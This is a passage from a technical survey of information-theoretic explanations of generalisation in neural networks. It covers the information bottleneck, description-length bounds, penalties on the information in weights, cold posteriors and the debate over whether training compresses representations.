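In *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby noted that if the label is a function of the input, shuffling the inputs leaves all the information terms unchanged, so mutual information cannot distinguish a simple rule from an essentially random one. They proposed treating the label as noisy, with probabilities that depend on how far the input is from the boundary between the classes. Mutual information then reflects the geometry of the inputs, but only because that geometry was built into the label probabilities.

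Restricting the encoder to what standard image classifiers can compute does not rule out the counterexample, because these networks can reproduce random labels even though they cannot compute every conceivable encoder. Fischer's noisy networks could not reproduce random labels, but the exact objective does not explain why.

Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues suggest learning the compressed features without labels, so that the encoder has no labels to memorise. They leave the theory of this approach to future work.

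### Adding a term for the encoder

Kawaguchi and colleagues accept the objection and add the missing quantity to the bound. Let φ be the trained encoder, up to some chosen layer of the network. Their main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

gap ≤ G₃ √{[(I(X;Z|Y) + I(φ;S)) ln 2 + G₂] / n} + G₁/√n.

I(X;Z|Y) is the penalty in Fischer's conditional entropy bottleneck. I(φ;S) measures how much the encoder depends on the training set, and is zero if training would produce the same encoder from any sample. It is very large for the memorising encoder, because that encoder reveals which inputs had the label 1 in training. For this encoder, I(φ;S) grows at least in proportion to n, so more data does not make the bound small.

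The proof first bounds the generalisation gap for a fixed encoder. It then shows that training is likely to produce one of at most 2^I(φ;S) encoders, up to a constant factor, and requires the bound to hold for all of them at once.

The theorem assumes independent examples from a single distribution, a bounded loss, and finitely many possible inputs and encoders, as on any digital computer. If the complexity is infinite or too large to be useful, one can round the representation and add to the bound twice the largest change in the loss that the rounding can cause. Coarser rounding reduces the information but increases this extra term, so one cannot improve the bound at will by changing the rounding.

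Part of the exponential dependence on complexity has moved into G₁, G₂ and G₃. Kawaguchi and colleagues describe the result for a fixed encoder as replacing this dependence with a linear one. For a given problem, G₂ and G₃ grow at most logarithmically with n, while G₁ also grows with the square root of I(φ;S). Suppose a fixed encoder has 2^20 equally likely codes, half of which always go with label 0 and half with label 1. A lookup table built from 50,000 examples contains fewer than 5 per cent of the codes. It makes no training errors but gets about 48 per cent of new examples wrong. I(X;Z|Y) is 19 bits, and √(19 ln 2 / 50,000) is only 0.016, so the G terms must account for the remaining factor of about 30. With more codes and proportionally more examples, this factor grows roughly as the square root of the number of codes, and therefore exponentially with I(X;Z|Y).

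The bound holds for every layer, so one can use the layer that gives the lowest value. Later layers retain less information about the input than earlier ones, but they are computed with more weights and depend more on the training set.

Kawaguchi and colleagues tested whether these quantities predict which networks have a large gap. They trained 216 small networks to sort points in a plane into five classes, while holding the estimated complexity roughly constant. The correlation with the gap in the loss was 0.38 for I(X;Z|Y) and 0.02 for the encoder term. Combining the two raised it only to 0.41.

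The evidence was stronger for 540 residual networks that differed in architecture, batch size and weight decay, each trained on a set of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images. The table gives correlations with the generalisation gap, measured in either loss or error rate.

| Estimated quantity | Rank correlation, loss | Linear correlation, loss | Linear correlation, error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| I(X;Z), average over layers | 0.85 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
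| I(X;Z\|Y), lowest layer | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| Information in all the weights | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| I(X;Z\|Y) + I(φ;S), lowest layer | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.76 |

The sum does best in every column, although average complexity alone ranks the networks almost as well. The networks are deterministic, so Kawaguchi and colleagues had to add noise to measure complexity, and they approximated the distribution of trained weights with normal distributions. The correlations therefore support the bound's choice of quantities more than its numerical value.

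### Counting the bits that describe a model

An older argument links generalisation to compression of the model rather than of its representation. *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (2026) explains that there are so few short models that a substantially wrong one is unlikely to fit all the data. A model that is wrong on at least a fraction ε of inputs fits n noiseless examples with probability at most (1 − ε)^n. At most 2^L models have a description of L bits in a code fixed beforehand, so the chance that at least one of them is that wrong and still fits is at most 2^L (1 − ε)^n. With 50,000 examples and 1,000 bits, this is below one in 100,000 for ε = 0.014. A 1,000-bit model that fits all the examples is therefore almost certainly wrong on less than 1.4 per cent of new ones.

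The memorising encoder has short codes but a long description, since it must list the training inputs that it maps to 1.

Sefidgaran, Zaidi and co-authors apply description length to representations in *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning* (2024) and a 2025 follow-up. They compare the encoder's distribution over codes with a reference distribution that must treat training and test examples symmetrically. Their bounds grow with the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, which detects the memorising encoder where a count of its codes does not. For example, given two inputs with label 1, one from the training set and one new, the encoder maps the first to 1 and the second to 0. Because the reference distribution is symmetric, it gives this outcome a probability of at most one half on average, so every such pair adds at least one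 bit. The total grows in proportion to n, as it should for an encoder that has only memorised.

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, object that this divergence does not directly measure how long a description the model needs. They connect the length of such a description to Kawaguchi and colleagues' encoder term. If the weights have finite precision, then

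I(φ;S) ≤ H(φ) ≤ H(W) ≤ average length of a code for the weights.

A network whose weights have a short description therefore also has a small encoder term. Writing out every weight gives a description that is far too long. At 32 bits per weight, the small Inception from the random-label experiment needs 52.8 million bits, or over 1,000 per training image.

Yang and colleagues instead estimate the length from the course of training, using a scheme called prequential coding. A sender transmits the training labels to a receiver who already has the images and the exact training procedure:

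1. Divide the training set into blocks, and send the labels of the first block without any prediction, at log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits each for ten classes.
2. Train the network on all blocks sent so far. The receiver can do the same.
3. Send the next block, using the network's predictions. A label with predicted probability q takes −log₂ q bits.
4. Repeat until all labels are sent. Then subtract the final network's cross-entropy on the whole training set.

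The difference is the prequential regret. If the labels are random, no network can predict the next block better than chance, and memorising 50,000 of them gives a regret of at least about 166,000 bits. Later blocks take few bits to encode if the labels have a learnable pattern.

Yang and colleagues prove that the expected regret is at least the information that the trained weights contain about the labels, given the inputs. For deterministic training, this information equals the entropy of the weights given the inputs, which they interpret as a description length. Their proof assumes that the final network gives the training labels at least as high a probability as one could assign them after inspecting the weights. This assumption fails for networks that underfit, and they cannot check it directly for real networks.

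They tested the regret on CIFAR-10 with the same range of 540 networks, training each one in 40 stages. Its linear correlation with the gap was 0.92 for both the loss and the error rate, and the rank correlations were 0.88. On CIFAR-100, with 99 networks, the linear correlations were also 0.9 or higher. The three outliers there were badly underfitted networks with negative regret. For comparison, Yang and colleagues quote a version of the combined measure whose linear correlation for the loss was 0.84, rather than the slightly better version in the table above.

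These high correlations are less surprising given that regret per example is a kind of generalisation gap, averaged over smaller training sets. The code length of each block is the loss on examples that the network has not yet trained on. We would therefore expect regret per example to track the final gap whether or not description length is the reason. With noiseless labels and deterministic training, the inputs determine the labels and hence the weights, so the description length in the theorem is zero and the regret measures only prediction errors.

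Yang and colleagues also derive a guarantee for a fixed pool of examples, split at random into m for training and n for testing. As stated, the bound allows all n test examples to be wrong, however small the regret. The proof includes the length of a description of the split, and a description that long could specify a labelling that is right on every training example and wrong on every test example. The threshold probability in the formula is always below 1 divided by the number of possible splits, which is exactly the chance that a random split puts all the errors of a labelling with n errors into the test set, so the bound cannot exclude this outcome.

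### What low complexity guarantees alone

For a fixed encoder, there is a simple guarantee in terms of the number of codes. With K codes and two classes there are only 2^K decoders that assign a class to each code, and with probability at least 1 − δ the gap is at most

√{[K ln 2 + ln(2/δ)] / 2n}.

For two codes, 50,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the bound on the generalisation gap is 0.7 percentage points. Low I(X;Z) gives a comparable guarantee only if the encoder doesn't have many rare codes. The bound requires an encoder that doesn't depend on the training examples, so it applies to one trained on other data and then frozen, which makes it useful for transfer learning. A small gap doesn't imply a small error, since an encoder that ignores its input has almost no gap but its output carries no information about the label.

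If the encoder has learned from the same examples, low I(X;Z) alone does not guarantee a small generalisation gap, as the memorising encoder shows. The encoder's dependence on the training set must also be limited, and that limit can even be enough by itself. When Kawaguchi and colleagues apply their theorem to the output layer, the whole network counts as the encoder and I(X;Z|Y) drops out, leaving only the information the network contains about its training set.

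## Limiting the information stored in the weights

An encoder that memorises its training set can still have a low I(X;Z), because the memorised labels are in the weights and hardly show in the codes. Achille and Soatto therefore penalise the information in the weights themselves. Their second Lagrangian is

L_S(W) + β_w I(W;S),

where L_S(W) is the cross-entropy on the training set, summed over all n examples. The information in the weights, I(W;S), measures how much the trained weights reveal about the training set, as Kawaguchi and colleagues' term I(φ;S) does for the encoder. Because the loss is a sum, β_w compares nats of training loss directly with nats of stored information. Anyone who averages the loss over the examples has to divide β_w by n to get the same objective.

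### Sending a network as a message

The idea of limiting the information in the weights goes back to 1993, when Hinton and van Camp published *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. They imagined a sender who knows the inputs and correct outputs of a training set, and a receiver who knows only the inputs. The sender trains a network, then transmits its weights and a correction for each example. More complex weights reduce the corrections but take longer to send. Hinton and van Camp concluded that a network generalises well if its weights contain much less information than the outputs of the training examples.

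Few weights need many decimal places, so they gave each weight Gaussian noise and let training adjust the amount. Suppose the sender and receiver agree beforehand on a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the prior. A weight with mean m and standard deviation s then costs

−ln s + (s² + m² − 1)/2 nats,

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the weight's distribution from the prior. A weight with mean 1 costs 0.82 nats if s is 0.5, and 4.61 nats if s is 0.01. If the noise is fixed, only m² varies, and the penalty reduces to ordinary weight decay.

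It may seem odd that a noisy weight is cheap to send, since the sender must still transmit some exact number. Hinton and van Camp's "bits back" argument explains why:

1. The sender uses a stream of random bits to pick an exact value w from the weight's distribution q, and transmits it with a code based on the prior p. To a precision t, this takes −ln p(w) − ln t nats.
2. The receiver uses the weights and corrections to recover the correct outputs, reruns the same training algorithm, and so obtains q.
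3. From q and w, the receiver works out which random bits the sender used. These bits can carry another message of −ln q(w) − ln t nats.
4. The net cost is ln[q(w)/p(w)], which averages to the divergence. The precision t cancels.

The information I(W;S) is the average code length of the weights over training sets under the best possible prior, which is the average distribution of trained weights. When β_w = 1, Achille and Soatto's objective is therefore the expected length of the whole message.

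### How memorisation lowers the training loss

Let x and y be the lists of training inputs and labels, and let θ be the unknown rule that generated the data, including its label noise. Achille and Soatto split the training loss in three steps:

1. The weights W determine the best predictions anyone could make from them, p(y|x,W). The network's own predictions q(y|x,W) may be worse. The loss is therefore H(y|x,W) plus the average divergence KL(p(y|x,W)‖q(y|x,W)).
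2. For someone who knows the weights, also learning the rule removes I(θ;y|x,W) of uncertainty. Hence H(y|x,W) = H(y|x,W,θ) + I(θ;y|x,W).
3. For someone who knows the rule, also seeing the weights removes I(y;W|x,θ). Hence H(y|x,W,θ) = H(y|x,θ) − I(y;W|x,θ).

Together these give

L_S(W) = H(y|x,θ) + I(θ;y|x,W) + E[KL(p(y|x,W)‖q(y|x,W))] − I(y;W|x,θ).

Achille and Soatto name the four terms as follows:

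- Intrinsic error, H(y|x,θ), is the label noise, which remains even for someone who knows the rule.
- Sufficiency, I(θ;y|x,W), is what the labels reveal about the rule and the weights have missed.
- Efficiency, the divergence, is the loss from using the weights badly.
- Overfitting, I(y;W|x,θ), is what the weights contain about the labels beyond the rule.

Label noise is the same for every network, and the sufficiency and efficiency terms cannot fall below zero. A network that has learned the rule and uses it well can therefore reduce its training loss further only by memorising noise.

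In a larger version of the noisy-bit example, the input has 1,024 fair bits and the label copies one of them with a 10 per cent error rate, but the learner does not know which one. Specifying the relevant bit takes log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits of information. A training set of 1,000 examples is almost certainly enough to identify it, because the relevant bit agrees with about 900 labels and each of the others with about 500.

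| What the weights store | Training loss | Least information in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 bits | 0 bits |
| The position of the relevant bit | 469 bits | 10 bits |
| All the labels | 0 bits | 479 bits |

Memorising all the labels brings the loss to zero, because an overfitting term of 469 bits cancels the label noise. Adding this term back to the objective would remove the gain, but nobody can compute it without knowing θ. Achille and Soatto use I(W;S) as an upper bound. Since the weights depend on the rule only through the training set,

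I(W;S) = I(W;θ) + I(W;S|θ),

and the overfitting term is at most I(W;S|θ). With β_w at 1 or above, the penalty cancels at least the whole gain from memorising. It also counts I(W;θ), the useful information about the rule, but this cannot exceed H(θ) however large the training set is. The information needed to memorise noise grows in proportion to n.

In the example, the objective is 1,000 bits for storing nothing, 469 + 10β_w for storing the position, and 479β_w for storing the labels. Storing the labels is best when β_w is below 1, storing the position is best between 1 and 53, and storing nothing is best above 53. With ten times as many examples, the upper limit rises to 531, while the lower one stays at 1. With real labels, there is therefore a range of β_w above 1 where a network can fit the data without memorising the noise, and the range widens as the training set grows.

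However, the overfitting term cannot exceed the label noise, so it is zero when the labels are noiseless, even if the network is a lookup table that guesses on every new input. Penalizing I(W;S) still discourages such a lookup table, because I(W;S) measures all the information the weights contain about the training set, whether or not the labels are noisy.

### The threshold for random labels

Random labels have no rule to learn. A network that guesses uniformly among ten classes has a loss of ln 10 = 2.30 nats per example. Storing one label in the weights removes this loss for that example but adds at least 2.30β_w to the penalty. For 10,000 examples, the objective is about 23,000 nats if the network stores nothing and at least 23,000β_w if it stores every label. Storing some of the labels gives a value in between. It is therefore best to memorise every label when β_w is below 1 and none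 when it is above 1. Neither the number of examples nor the number of weights affects this threshold, as long as the network is large enough to hold the labels.

In *The Information Complexity of Learning Tasks, their Structure and their Distance*, Achille, Paolini and colleagues (2019) use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a model, to describe how real labels differ from random ones. They plot the lowest training loss that a program of each length can reach. With real labels, the loss falls steeply at first because short programs can use structure that many examples share. Counting blue pixels, for example, separates many pictures of aeroplanes from pictures of fireplaces. Once the shared structure is used up, the model can only memorise, and each further nat of reduction in loss takes one more nat of program length. With random labels, the model can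 only memorise from the start. They show that the multiplier above which a constant prediction becomes best is at least 1 for any dataset, and exactly 1 for typical random labels.

### Computing the penalty

I(W;S) depends on the distribution of trained weights averaged over all possible training sets, and this distribution is unknown. Achille and Soatto replace it with a fixed prior p(w), as the variational bottleneck does with the distribution of codes. The divergence KL(q(w|S)‖p(w)), averaged over training sets, is then an upper bound on I(W;S).

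They multiply each weight by random noise with mean 1, so that its logarithm follows a normal distribution with variance α. Their prior spreads probability evenly over the logarithm of the weight's size, so a weight between 0.01 and 0.1 is as likely as one between 0.1 and 1. On this scale the prior is flat, and the divergence from a flat distribution is minus the entropy, up to a constant. Each weight therefore costs

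−½ ln α + C nats.

Reducing α from 0.01 to 0.0001 specifies the weight to within about 1 per cent instead of 10 and adds 2.30 nats, as much information as one ten-class label.

Training adjusts the mean and the noise of every weight by gradient descent, using the reparameterisation trick. The cross-entropy keeps the noise low in weights where an error would spoil the predictions, and the penalty raises it in the others. For stability, Achille and Soatto gave all the weights in a convolutional filter the same α. At β_w = 1 the method coincides with variational inference, a standard way to approximate Bayesian learning.

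### Memorisation on CIFAR-10

Achille and Soatto tested the threshold with a small AlexNet trained on CIFAR-10 images with completely random labels. They trained it without weight decay or data augmentation, and used batches of 500 images to reduce the noise of gradient descent. At each training set size they tried, the network memorised the labels when β_w was small and failed to fit them when it was large, with a sharp change near β_w = 1.

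They then trained the small AlexNet, an all-convolutional network and a residual network on 10,000 random labels, with values of β_w from 0.01 to 100. All three switched from complete memorisation to underfitting at similar values somewhat below 1, with the residual network closest to 1. This is good evidence that the information in the weights matters more here than the architecture. With real labels, the AlexNet still fitted the data over a wide range of β_w above 1, and its test accuracy was highest near 1.

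In another experiment they set β_w to 0.1, low enough to allow memorisation, and replaced a growing share of 30,000 labels with random ones. The computed information in the weights rose with the share of random labels. With all labels random, it was about 3 nats per example higher than with the true labels, compared with a theoretical 2.30 nats for a ten-class label. The unknown constant C cancels in this difference.

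The extra 0.7 nats may also explain why the transition comes early. If memorising a label adds 3 nats to the computable bound but removes only 2.30 nats of loss, it stops being worthwhile at β_w = 2.30/3, or about 0.77. This estimate is rough because the number of nats each label adds may differ between β_w = 0.1 and the transition.

Achille and Soatto also compared two measures of a network's complexity, the information in its weights and the number of weights. They widened the all-convolutional network by multiplying the number of filters in each layer, and trained it on the real labels with weight decay. Its test error levelled off. They then kept the width fixed and varied β_w. The test error followed the classic U-shaped curve, with underfitting when the weights held too little information and overfitting when they held too much. This supports information as the better measure, though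 only for one architecture and one dataset.

Baygorrea and Gomes (2026), in *An Information Budget for Label-Noise Memorization, and What Statistical Complexity Tracks*, measured memorised noise in a network's predictions instead of its weights, using the mutual information between the prediction and the noisy label given the true class. In 89 training runs with small networks on MNIST, this quantity rose on the training set as the networks memorised more wrong labels, but it stayed near zero on new images with freshly drawn noisy labels. Memorised noise therefore helps predict noisy labels only for the examples it came from, as the overfitting term implies.

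Their results also show that wrong labels can have structure. When they replaced every label with a randomly chosen wrong class, test accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent, far below guessing, yet the predictions carried information about the true class. Such a label rules out one of the ten classes, so it conveys ln(10/9) = 0.105 nats about the true class. By the argument above, learning from a large enough training set of these labels should be worthwhile over a range of β_w above 1.

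*Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks trained separately on the same random labels agree on the training images but differ substantially on new ones. The memorised labels therefore do little to determine how a network behaves on other images. Where the random starting weights determine that behaviour, they add nothing to I(W;S), which measures only the information the weights contain about the training data.

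### Guarantees for new data

Penalising I(W;S) also has a theoretical justification that I(X;Z) lacks. Bounds from PAC-Bayes theory apply to networks that draw their weights from a distribution q(w|S), which may depend on the training set in any way, as long as the prior p(w) does not. For a loss between 0 and M and any fixed λ above ½, the expected loss on new data is at most

[average training loss + λM KL(q‖p)/n] / [1 − 1/(2λ)],

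where the training loss and the divergence are also averages over training sets. Apart from constant factors, this is the weight objective with β_w = λM. The best prior is again the average distribution of trained weights, and the divergence then averages to I(W;S).

For example, suppose a network has an error rate of 5 per cent on 50,000 training examples and a divergence of 1,000 nats. With λ = 2, the bound on its expected test error is 12 per cent. A network that has memorised 50,000 random ten-class labels has a divergence of at least 115,000 nats, so its bound is at least 610 per cent. A bound above 100 per cent guarantees nothing, which is the right result here because such a network can only guess on new images.

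Clipping the cross-entropy at ln 10 gives M = 2.30, so the condition on λ requires β_w to exceed 1.15. The bound thus supports values of β_w slightly above the threshold for random labels, but not values below it.

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *PAC-Bayes Information Bottleneck*, start from a related result by Xu and Raginsky. For a loss between 0 and 1, the expected generalisation gap is at most

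√[I(W;S)/(2n)].

With 50,000 examples and 1,000 nats, the gap is at most 10 percentage points. The bound also covers the memorising encoder from the previous section, whose gap was 50 percentage points despite its low I(X;Z). A gap that large requires I(W;S) to be at least n/2, or 25,000 nats for 50,000 examples. Every network that generalises badly on average must therefore store a lot of information about its training set. The converse does not hold, because a network can store irrelevant facts about the data without making worse predictions.

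To estimate I(W;S), Wang and colleagues assume Gaussian distributions for the weights. They approximate how much the weights would vary between training sets by imagining resampling the data. They then measure how far training has moved the weights relative to that variation. They report that the estimate helps explain how generalisation changes with label noise, network width and batch size. However, the estimate determines I(W;S) only up to a factor, so one cannot insert it directly into the bound.

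### Flat minima

The penalty is also connected to the shape of the training loss. A minimum is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it a lot. Since the 1990s, researchers have suspected that flat minima generalise better because their weights take fewer digits to describe.

Multiplicative noise makes the connection explicit. Suppose that moving weight w_i by a small amount δ raises the training loss by h_i δ². Noise of log-variance α_i then raises the loss by about α_i w_i² h_i on average. Including the penalty, the part of the objective that depends on α_i is

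α_i w_i² h_i − (β_w/2) ln α_i,

which is smallest at α_i = β_w/(2w_i² h_i). Flatter directions get more noise. Inserting this value into the penalty and adding up K weights, Achille and Soatto obtain, apart from the constant C,

I(W;S) ≤ ½ Σ ln(2w_i² h_i/β_w) ≤ ½ K [ln Σw_i² + ln Σh_i − ln(K²β_w/2)].

A hundredfold drop in curvature reduces the first bound by 2.30 nats per weight.

Curvature alone is an unreliable guide to the information in the weights. In a network of ReLU units, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the next doesn't change any prediction. The curvature for the doubled weights falls by a factor of four, but w_i² h_i stays the same, so the first bound does not change. The second bound can change, because it separates the size of the weights from the curvature. Achille and Soatto note that flatness limits the information in the weights, but weights with little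 information need not lie at a flat minimum.

According to *Where is the Information in a Deep Neural Network?* (Achille, Paolini and Soatto, 2019), I(W;S) is small if changing one training example and retraining with the same random choices moves the weights only a little compared with how far they can move before predictions change. This requires stable training as well as a flat minimum. In a one-parameter toy problem, where the quantities could be estimated directly, smaller batches led to flatter minima and less information in the weights, but the usual estimate from curvature was too high by orders of magnitude.

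### From weights to representations

Less information in the weights also limits how much a representation can contain about its input. Take one linear layer whose weights all have multiplicative noise of log-variance α, with fresh noise for every input. Assuming that the inputs are uncorrelated and the outputs roughly Gaussian, Achille and Soatto prove that the sum of complexity and total correlation, I(X;Z) + TC(Z), lies between g(α) and g(α) + c nats per output, where

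g(α) = −½ ln(1 − e^(−α)),

and c is at most 1 and shrinks as the number of inputs grows. At α = 0.01, g is 2.30 nats. At α = 1, it is 0.23 nats. A stronger penalty on the weights raises α and thereby lowers the complexity of the layer. By the result on nuisances, lower complexity at the same relevant information leaves less room for irrelevant detail.

By the data processing inequality, a deep network can transmit no more information than its most restrictive layer allows. This bound can be very loose. For a layer with 192 outputs and α = 0.01, it is 635 nats, although identifying one of ten classes requires only 2.30.

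Achille and Soatto tested the prediction on MNIST digits partly covered by ten small squares at random positions. As they increased β_w, the representation contained less information about the squares, while the relevant information stayed the same. They also trained networks to recognise 40 attributes of faces and then reconstructed the faces from the representation. At high β_w, the reconstructions kept the original's hair colour, sex and expression but changed the background and hairstyle.

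An ordinary trained network has fixed weights, so the bound does not apply to it directly. Achille, Paolini and Soatto acknowledge that one can often reconstruct the input image from the last layer, so the layer is far from minimal. They therefore define effective information as the information about the input that would survive if one added as much noise to the weights as the objective tolerates. They show that effective information falls when the weights contain less information, as measured by curvature. The layer may still contain irrelevant details, but the classifier does not rely on them.

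### The arbitrary constant

A serious objection to the prior is that it is not a probability distribution, because a flat distribution over all possible logarithms has no finite total. The constant C in the penalty is therefore arbitrary, and Achille and Soatto concede that this makes the PAC-Bayes bound on the test error vacuous. They reply that a constant does not affect which weights minimise the objective, and that their prior resembles the real distribution of trained weights.

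Restricting the prior to a finite range makes C finite but does not restore the guarantee. If the prior covers sizes from 10⁻⁸ to 1, a weight with α = 1, whose noise is larger than the weight itself, still contributes about 1.5 nats. For a network with 1.4 million weights, this adds up to 2.1 million nats, 18 times the information in 50,000 random labels.

Gaussian priors avoid the infinite constant, and Dziugaite and Roy used one in 2017 to obtain a non-vacuous bound for a deep network. Achille, Paolini and Soatto also use a Gaussian prior but admit that, in typical networks, the description of the weights is still far longer than that of the labels. They argue that the important quantity is how the information changes with β_w, not its absolute value. This reasonably justifies the CIFAR-10 experiments, which depend only on differences, but not the test-error bounds, which need the absolute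 value.

### Cold posteriors

The best value of β_w raises a different problem. With a fixed prior p(w), the distribution of weights that minimises the average training loss plus β_w times the divergence is

q(w) ∝ p(w) exp[−L_S(w)/β_w].

The factor exp[−L_S(w)] is the probability that the network assigns to the training labels, so β_w = 1 gives Bayes's rule. Halving β_w has the same effect as counting every training example twice. If the prior and the model are right and the computation is exact, this should make predictions worse on average. Yet since 2019 several groups have found that Bayesian neural networks often predict better with a distribution more concentrated than the one Bayes's rule gives. This is called the cold posterior effect, after a temperature T that has the same role as β_w.

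A cold posterior raises both the prior and the likelihood of the labels to the power 1/T, whereas β_w changes only the weight of the labels. For a Gaussian prior, a cold posterior is equivalent to setting β_w = T and multiplying the prior's variance by T. Results for the two may therefore not match exactly.

The effect does not contradict the random-label experiment. The gain from memorising noise is at most the label noise, and image benchmarks have little of it. A network trained on them with β_w below 1 therefore has little noise to memorise, so the threshold need not be the best setting. Some researchers attribute the effect to clean labels, since collectors filter and check their images more carefully than the usual model of the labels assumes. Others point to unsuitable priors or data augmentation. Izmailov and colleagues found in 2021 that augmentation caused most of the effect in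 their experiments, but Nabarro and colleagues still observed it in 2022 with a more principled treatment of augmentation.

Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) show in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that the effect can arise even when the model and prior are correct. The cause is giving every weight independent noise, a common shortcut that Achille and Soatto's method also takes. Suppose all the inputs in a linear regression lie along one direction, so that the data determine only the sum of the weights. The exact posterior allows individual weights to vary widely as long as their errors cancel, which independent errors cannot do.

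If a prediction has a variance of 1 before training and 0.01 under the exact posterior, Odgers and colleagues' formula shows that the best independent noise gives it a variance of 0.02 with two weights and 0.91 with 1,024 weights. With 1,024 weights, the prediction is therefore almost as uncertain as it was before training, and a temperature of about 0.01 is needed to restore the right variance. Odgers and colleagues prove that, on average over the training inputs, independent noise never gives too little variance in this kind of regression. It can give too little for inputs unlike the training data, and a temperature above 1 may then work better.

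Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin (2026), in *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks*, tested the competing explanations on MNIST, Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10, without data augmentation. They combined four priors with several approximate methods and varied the temperature from 1 to 10⁻⁷. The choice of prior made little difference. Methods with independent Gaussian noise showed a strong cold posterior effect and performed worst overall, even at their best temperatures. Methods that train a group of networks and push their weights apart were much less sensitive to temperature. This suggests that the form of the noise is a major cause, although Cheng and colleagues kept the settings of each prior fixed and tuned the methods only lightly.

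The effect also appears outside image classification. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports that lower temperatures were associated with better performance when Bayesian networks learned to play simple video games. For training with independent noise, β_w = 1 is therefore a sensible starting point for a search on held-out data, but a poor choice without that search.

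## Compression and memorisation in networks trained without a penalty

Most developers train networks on cross-entropy alone, with no penalty on the information in the representation or in the weights. This is equivalent to setting β = 0 in the bottleneck objective, which then scores all sufficient representations equally. If these networks still end up with nearly minimal representations, something in the training procedure must favour them. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued in 2017 that stochastic gradient descent favours them, and that this is largely why deep networks do not overfit.

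### Fitting, then compression

The networks in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* were small enough to check on every possible input. Each input had 12 bits, giving 4,096 possible patterns, and the label followed a rule with so little noise that I(X;Y) was about 0.99 bits. The networks had up to seven fully connected hidden layers, narrowing from 12 units to 2. Their units used tanh, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained 50 networks from different random starting weights, each on a random 85 per cent of the patterns.

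The exact complexity I(X;Z) of a deterministic layer hardly ever changes during training, so measuring a change requires coarsening the layer's outputs first. "Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information" divided the range from −1 to 1 into 30 equal intervals, recorded which interval each unit's output fell into, and computed I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) from these records.

The layers gained information about the label in the first few hundred passes through the data, then lost information about the input over the next several thousand. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called this second phase compression and attributed it to noise in training. At first, all batches of training examples push the weights in much the same direction. After about 350 passes, when the training error is small, the differences between batches dominate and the weights move almost at random. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby argued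 that this random movement among weights with low training error leads to layers that retain as little information about the input as that error allows.

They also found that the trained layers lay close to the information curve. With labels this clean, that alone is weak evidence of compression. The curve is almost flat beyond the point where a representation holds nearly all the label information, so any layer that holds this much lies close to the curve, however much irrelevant detail it retains.

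Even in Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's own experiments, compression was not always beneficial. When they trained the networks on only 5 per cent of the patterns, the layers lost information about the true label during the second phase. They attributed this overfitting largely to compression.

### Saturated units

In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) tested three parts of this account: that training has two phases, that compression causes good generalisation, and that the randomness of gradient descent causes compression. They had already concluded in the 2018 conference version that none of these holds in general.

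Their first objection concerns using intervals with tanh units. An example is a single unit z = tanh(wx), with x spread evenly between −1 and 1 and z sorted into the same 30 intervals.

| Weight w | Where the outputs fall | Measured complexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | The two middle intervals | 1.00 bits |
| 1 | 24 of the 30 intervals | 4.55 bits |
| 50 | 97% in the two outermost intervals | 1.33 bits |

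The exact output determines x for all three weights, so the unit never discards information about x. The measured complexity still rises and then falls as the weight grows, and weights grow during training. A ReLU unit's output has no upper limit, so larger weights spread its positive outputs over more intervals of a given width and don't cause the measured complexity to fall.

Goldfeld and Polyanskiy describe how Saxe and colleagues trained the same network once with tanh units and once with ReLU units. The ReLU network showed compression only in its last layer, which used sigmoid units. In its other layers, the measured information seemed to rise throughout training. The same contrast appeared with another pair of unit types, one bounded on both sides and the other on only one side.

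Saxe and colleagues tested the link between compression and generalisation in deep linear networks, whose test error can be calculated, and found that some generalised well without compressing. Against the third claim, they reproduced the compression phase with full-batch gradient descent, which uses the whole training set at every step and so has no variation between batches. *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?* (2020) notes that, conversely, the ReLU networks of Saxe and colleagues went through the same change from consistent to noisy gradients without compressing.

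One of their results partly supports the original idea. When only part of the input was relevant to the task, the hidden layers lost information about the irrelevant part. But they lost it while the network was fitting the labels, not in a later phase, and the total information about the input could rise at the same time.

The exchange became heated, and one response, quoted in *Information Bottleneck* (2021), said that Saxe and colleagues "don't know how to estimate mutual information correctly". The 2021 paper also lists the studies in a 2020 review by Geiger, of which six observed compression, six did not, and nine had mixed results. To compute mutual information exactly rather than estimate it, the paper trained networks whose numbers take only a limited set of values. The output layer always compressed, but whether the hidden layers compressed depended on the type of unit. The original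 result was therefore not just an artefact of the intervals, but Saxe and colleagues were right that some networks do not compress in their hidden layers.

The type of unit also does not determine on its own whether a network compresses. *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) adjusted the intervals to the range of each network's outputs. With this adjustment, some ReLU networks compressed and others did not, and the average over 50 starting points showed no distinct phases. Networks with several other types of unbounded unit also compressed, though less than tanh networks. According to *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022), the same experiments showed strong compression under weight decay.

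Some researchers trained a second network to reconstruct the image from a layer's activations, which gives a lower bound on I(X;Z). In at least one such study, a convolutional ReLU network appeared to compress MNIST digits. But the lower bound can fall even if I(X;Z) does not, because the image may only have become harder to reconstruct.

### Compression as clustering

Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018) explained what the measurements had been tracking in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*. They added a small amount of Gaussian noise to every unit and developed a reliable way to estimate I(X;Z). With this noise, I(X;Z) measures how well one can identify the input from the noisy output.

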